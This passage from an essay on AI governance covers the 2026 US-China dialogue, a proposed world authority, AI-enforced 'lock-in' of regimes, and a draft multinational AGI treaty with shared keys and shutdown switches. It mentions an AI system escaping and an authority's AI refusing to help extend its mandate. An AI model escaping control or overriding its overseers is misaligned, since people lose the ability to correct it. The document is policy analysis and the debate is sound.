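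The order of steps would matter again, as it did in 1946. A country that replaced its army first would be vulnerable to one that hadn't. Both countries might have to replace their armies a few units at a time, with inspectors watching. They would also have to get the treaty right, because the new armies would enforce any mistakes in it as strictly as its other terms.

### What governments and companies agreed in 2026

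The agreements of 2026 are far less demanding. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen later that month would take the dialogue further.

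As Bessent described it, the dialogue doesn't limit what either country may build. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A warning channel could still prevent a war if an AI system escaped and one country mistook it for an attack by the other. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963 didn't limit any weapons either. Less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test, though the fright of the Cuban missile crisis probably contributed to both agreements.

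The White House accord, signed on 29 September by Trump and the heads of six technology companies, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Auditors might make it easier to see when a company cuts corners, but the accord wouldn't stop a company from deciding it had to. It also doesn't cover Chinese companies.

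*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much stronger treaty, under which governments would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until they had proper protection against its dangers. It mainly discusses the danger that AI could cause human extinction, so governments that trusted their AI to obey them would have less reason to sign.

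### A single world authority

Even a strong treaty can fail if a powerful country leaves. A world authority could prevent that. *What is lock in* describes Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or even a set of rules that every country's AI enforced. It might leave schools, taxes and most laws to national governments, as long as nobody could challenge it on the things it did control.

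This would be the most complete way out of the competition described so far. The authority could stop arms races and races between AI companies. It could set a minimum tax on robots everywhere, limit waste heat, and divide up the stars before anyone launched a probe. Separate treaties could do the same, but each would need its own way to stop countries from cheating or leaving.

A world authority might also come about without anyone planning one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI soon developed superintelligence that nobody else could resist. The project's board would decide whom the AI obeyed, so in effect it would govern the world. Forethought would therefore prefer that a coalition of democracies run the project, rather than one company or country. Each country's share of the votes would be fixed in advance, so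 that no government could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens.

Forethought doesn't think every country should have a say. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. These results are a reason to worry about a global vote, but excluding countries would leave most of humanity under an authority they hadn't chosen.

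### How an authority could last indefinitely

Past rulers lost power because they died, their heirs wanted something different, their soldiers rebelled or a foreign army invaded. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in their 2022 report "AGI and Lock-in" that AI could remove all these causes.

A constitution needs people to interpret it, and those people disagree and eventually die. An AI that understood what its drafters wanted could interpret the constitution instead. The AI's goals and knowledge would be stored as numbers, which computers can copy exactly, so the same AI could answer the same question in the same way 10,000 years later.

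If one copy of the AI were damaged, copies elsewhere could correct it. But AI that enforces laws also has to learn, and what it learns might gradually change its goals. Suppose each generation of AI keeps 99% of the previous generation's goals. After 100 generations, only 37% of the original goals would remain. To prevent this, the authority could reload the original AI and have it check each new generation. MacAskill compares this to bringing back the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what they meant by the American constitution.

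Finally, the authority needs to enforce its decisions. If every soldier and police officer were an AI loyal to the constitution, no general could lead a coup. The AIs would also stop anyone from building an army with other loyalties. If the authority had no foreign rivals, Finnveden and colleagues think it could last for millions of years, or perhaps trillions, whether it enforced a bill of rights or the wishes of a dictator.

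MacAskill adds several other ways values could last. Rulers might live forever, or replace their officials with copies of themselves. They might create citizens who sincerely liked the regime, so they wouldn't need to spy on anyone. Even without a world authority, each country could preserve its own system if defence became much easier than attack.

A regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. It could use ten years in power to make itself secure for another 20, and those 20 years to prepare for the next 40. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and this chance halves in each later period. It then has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stayed at 1% a year instead, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about 0.004%. The regime's long-term survival therefore depends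 on whether it can keep reducing the risk.

MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. He roughly estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the future's value by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

### Doubts about permanent control

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had earlier relied on lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he admits that his discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and rested partly on informal notes by Riedel. "AGI and Lock-in" is much more thorough, but nobody can test a claim about a million years.

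Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that MacAskill's case depends on one power taking over the world and keeping the same values, and that the only plausible route MacAskill describes is an AI improving itself extremely fast, which Hanson doubts will happen. He adds that even a power that kept control of Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. His first point is stronger against MacAskill's earlier work than against the later essay, in which strong defences could also preserve many separate regimes. His second is a good objection to the word "forever", but a tyranny that lasted a billion years would still be terrible for the people living under it.

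Exact copying protects against random damage, but it also reproduces any flaw in the original AI. Suppose three AI guards with different designs each have a 1 in 100 chance of falling for a trick. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three fall for it is one in a million, compared with 1 in 100 if the guards are identical. A regime could use a mixture of designs, but that would make it harder to ensure that all the guards had exactly the same goals.

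The founders might also fail to agree on what to preserve. If their constitution were vague, the AI would have to ask someone what it meant, and factions would fight over who that should be. A precise constitution would eventually become outdated. For example, a rule that every citizen has one vote would produce strange results once a citizen could make a million copies of herself. Allowing amendments could avoid this, but would make the authority less permanent.

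These doubts make a lock-in lasting trillions of years look less likely, but they apply much less strongly to one lasting a few centuries, which would still be bad for the people living through it.

### The same power can end a race or protect a tyrant

Like a government with universal surveillance, an authority that could find hidden weapons laboratories and defeat anyone who defended them could also crush its political opponents. People who dislike their government today can sometimes move abroad, or hope that a better-run country will put pressure on it, but they could do neither under a world authority.

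As a rough comparison, suppose rivalry between states carries a 0.5% annual risk of a terrible war, and each war is followed by a century of rebuilding. Peace would then last 200 years on average, so people would spend a third of their time rebuilding. A world authority would prevent the wars but might become a permanent tyranny. If living under tyranny is as bad as rebuilding, the authority is the better choice as long as the chance of tyranny is below a third.

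A regime that tortured its opponents would be much worse than a century of rebuilding, so the acceptable risk would be lower. The comparison also assumes that rivalry would last forever. Rivals who avoid war for now might later find a safer arrangement, which people under a permanent tyranny couldn't do, but a war that killed everyone would also be permanent. The invented numbers can't show which choice is right, but they do show how much depends on the chance of tyranny, so that chance is worth trying to reduce.

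### Limits, expiry dates and divided powers

An authority's mandate could be limited to preventing nuclear war and the release of man-made diseases, with no power over taxes, speech or elections. Its inspectors could be allowed to report only forbidden weapons. However, an authority strong enough to disarm every government could probably extend its own mandate, unless its AI refused to help.

Some limits may be easiest to agree on before they matter. MacAskill suggests that new space laws could require international agreement for any claim beyond the solar system. He thinks such a clause would probably meet little opposition now, because few officials expect anyone to travel that far soon.

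Other proposals divide control of the AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone. But major decisions, such as changing the AI's basic goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted AI model, and unlocking it would require six of them. The leaders of all nine would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

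If each founder independently had a 10% chance of becoming a dictatorship, the chance that six or more would become one would be less than one in 10,000. But these risks aren't independent for real governments. Several European democracies collapsed in the 1920s and 1930s, partly for similar reasons. Half of the data centres would also be on American soil, where the army might disconnect the switches before anyone used them.

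A leader could also use a switch for a bad reason. If each of the nine leaders had a 1% chance of doing so each year, the annual chance of a needless shutdown would be about 9%. That risk may be worth accepting, since restarting a data centre is easier than removing a dictator who controls it.

Forethought also wants the arrangement to be temporary. Under its draft, members would have to make a permanent agreement within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This follows the example of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* says that the United States and its partners signed interim agreements in 1964 that gave the United States about 60% of the votes. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. Talks on a permanent arrangement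 began in 1969, and it took effect in 1973, with no member allowed more than 40% of the votes.

The United States did give up its majority, but losing control of a satellite network didn't threaten its survival. A country that controlled superintelligence would have much more to lose when the interim treaty ended, and it might be strong enough to keep control anyway. The founders could build the AI to stop following the treaty's terms on the end date, but they would have to do this before any of them became powerful enough to block it.

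Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that the living wouldn't have to obey the dead. MacAskill notes that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation, which might make more sense if digital people could experience a century in one calendar year.

An expiry date also needs a rule for what happens if the members cannot agree on a replacement. If the authority ended unless six of the nine founders voted to renew it, any four could restart the arms race by refusing. If it continued by default, members who liked their position in it could keep the authority for ever by rejecting every alternative. One compromise would be to end most of its powers on the expiry date but keep a few bans on the worst weapons. The AI enforcing those bans would still have to be strong enough to defeat any government that broke them, and its designers might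 get only one chance to write its instructions.
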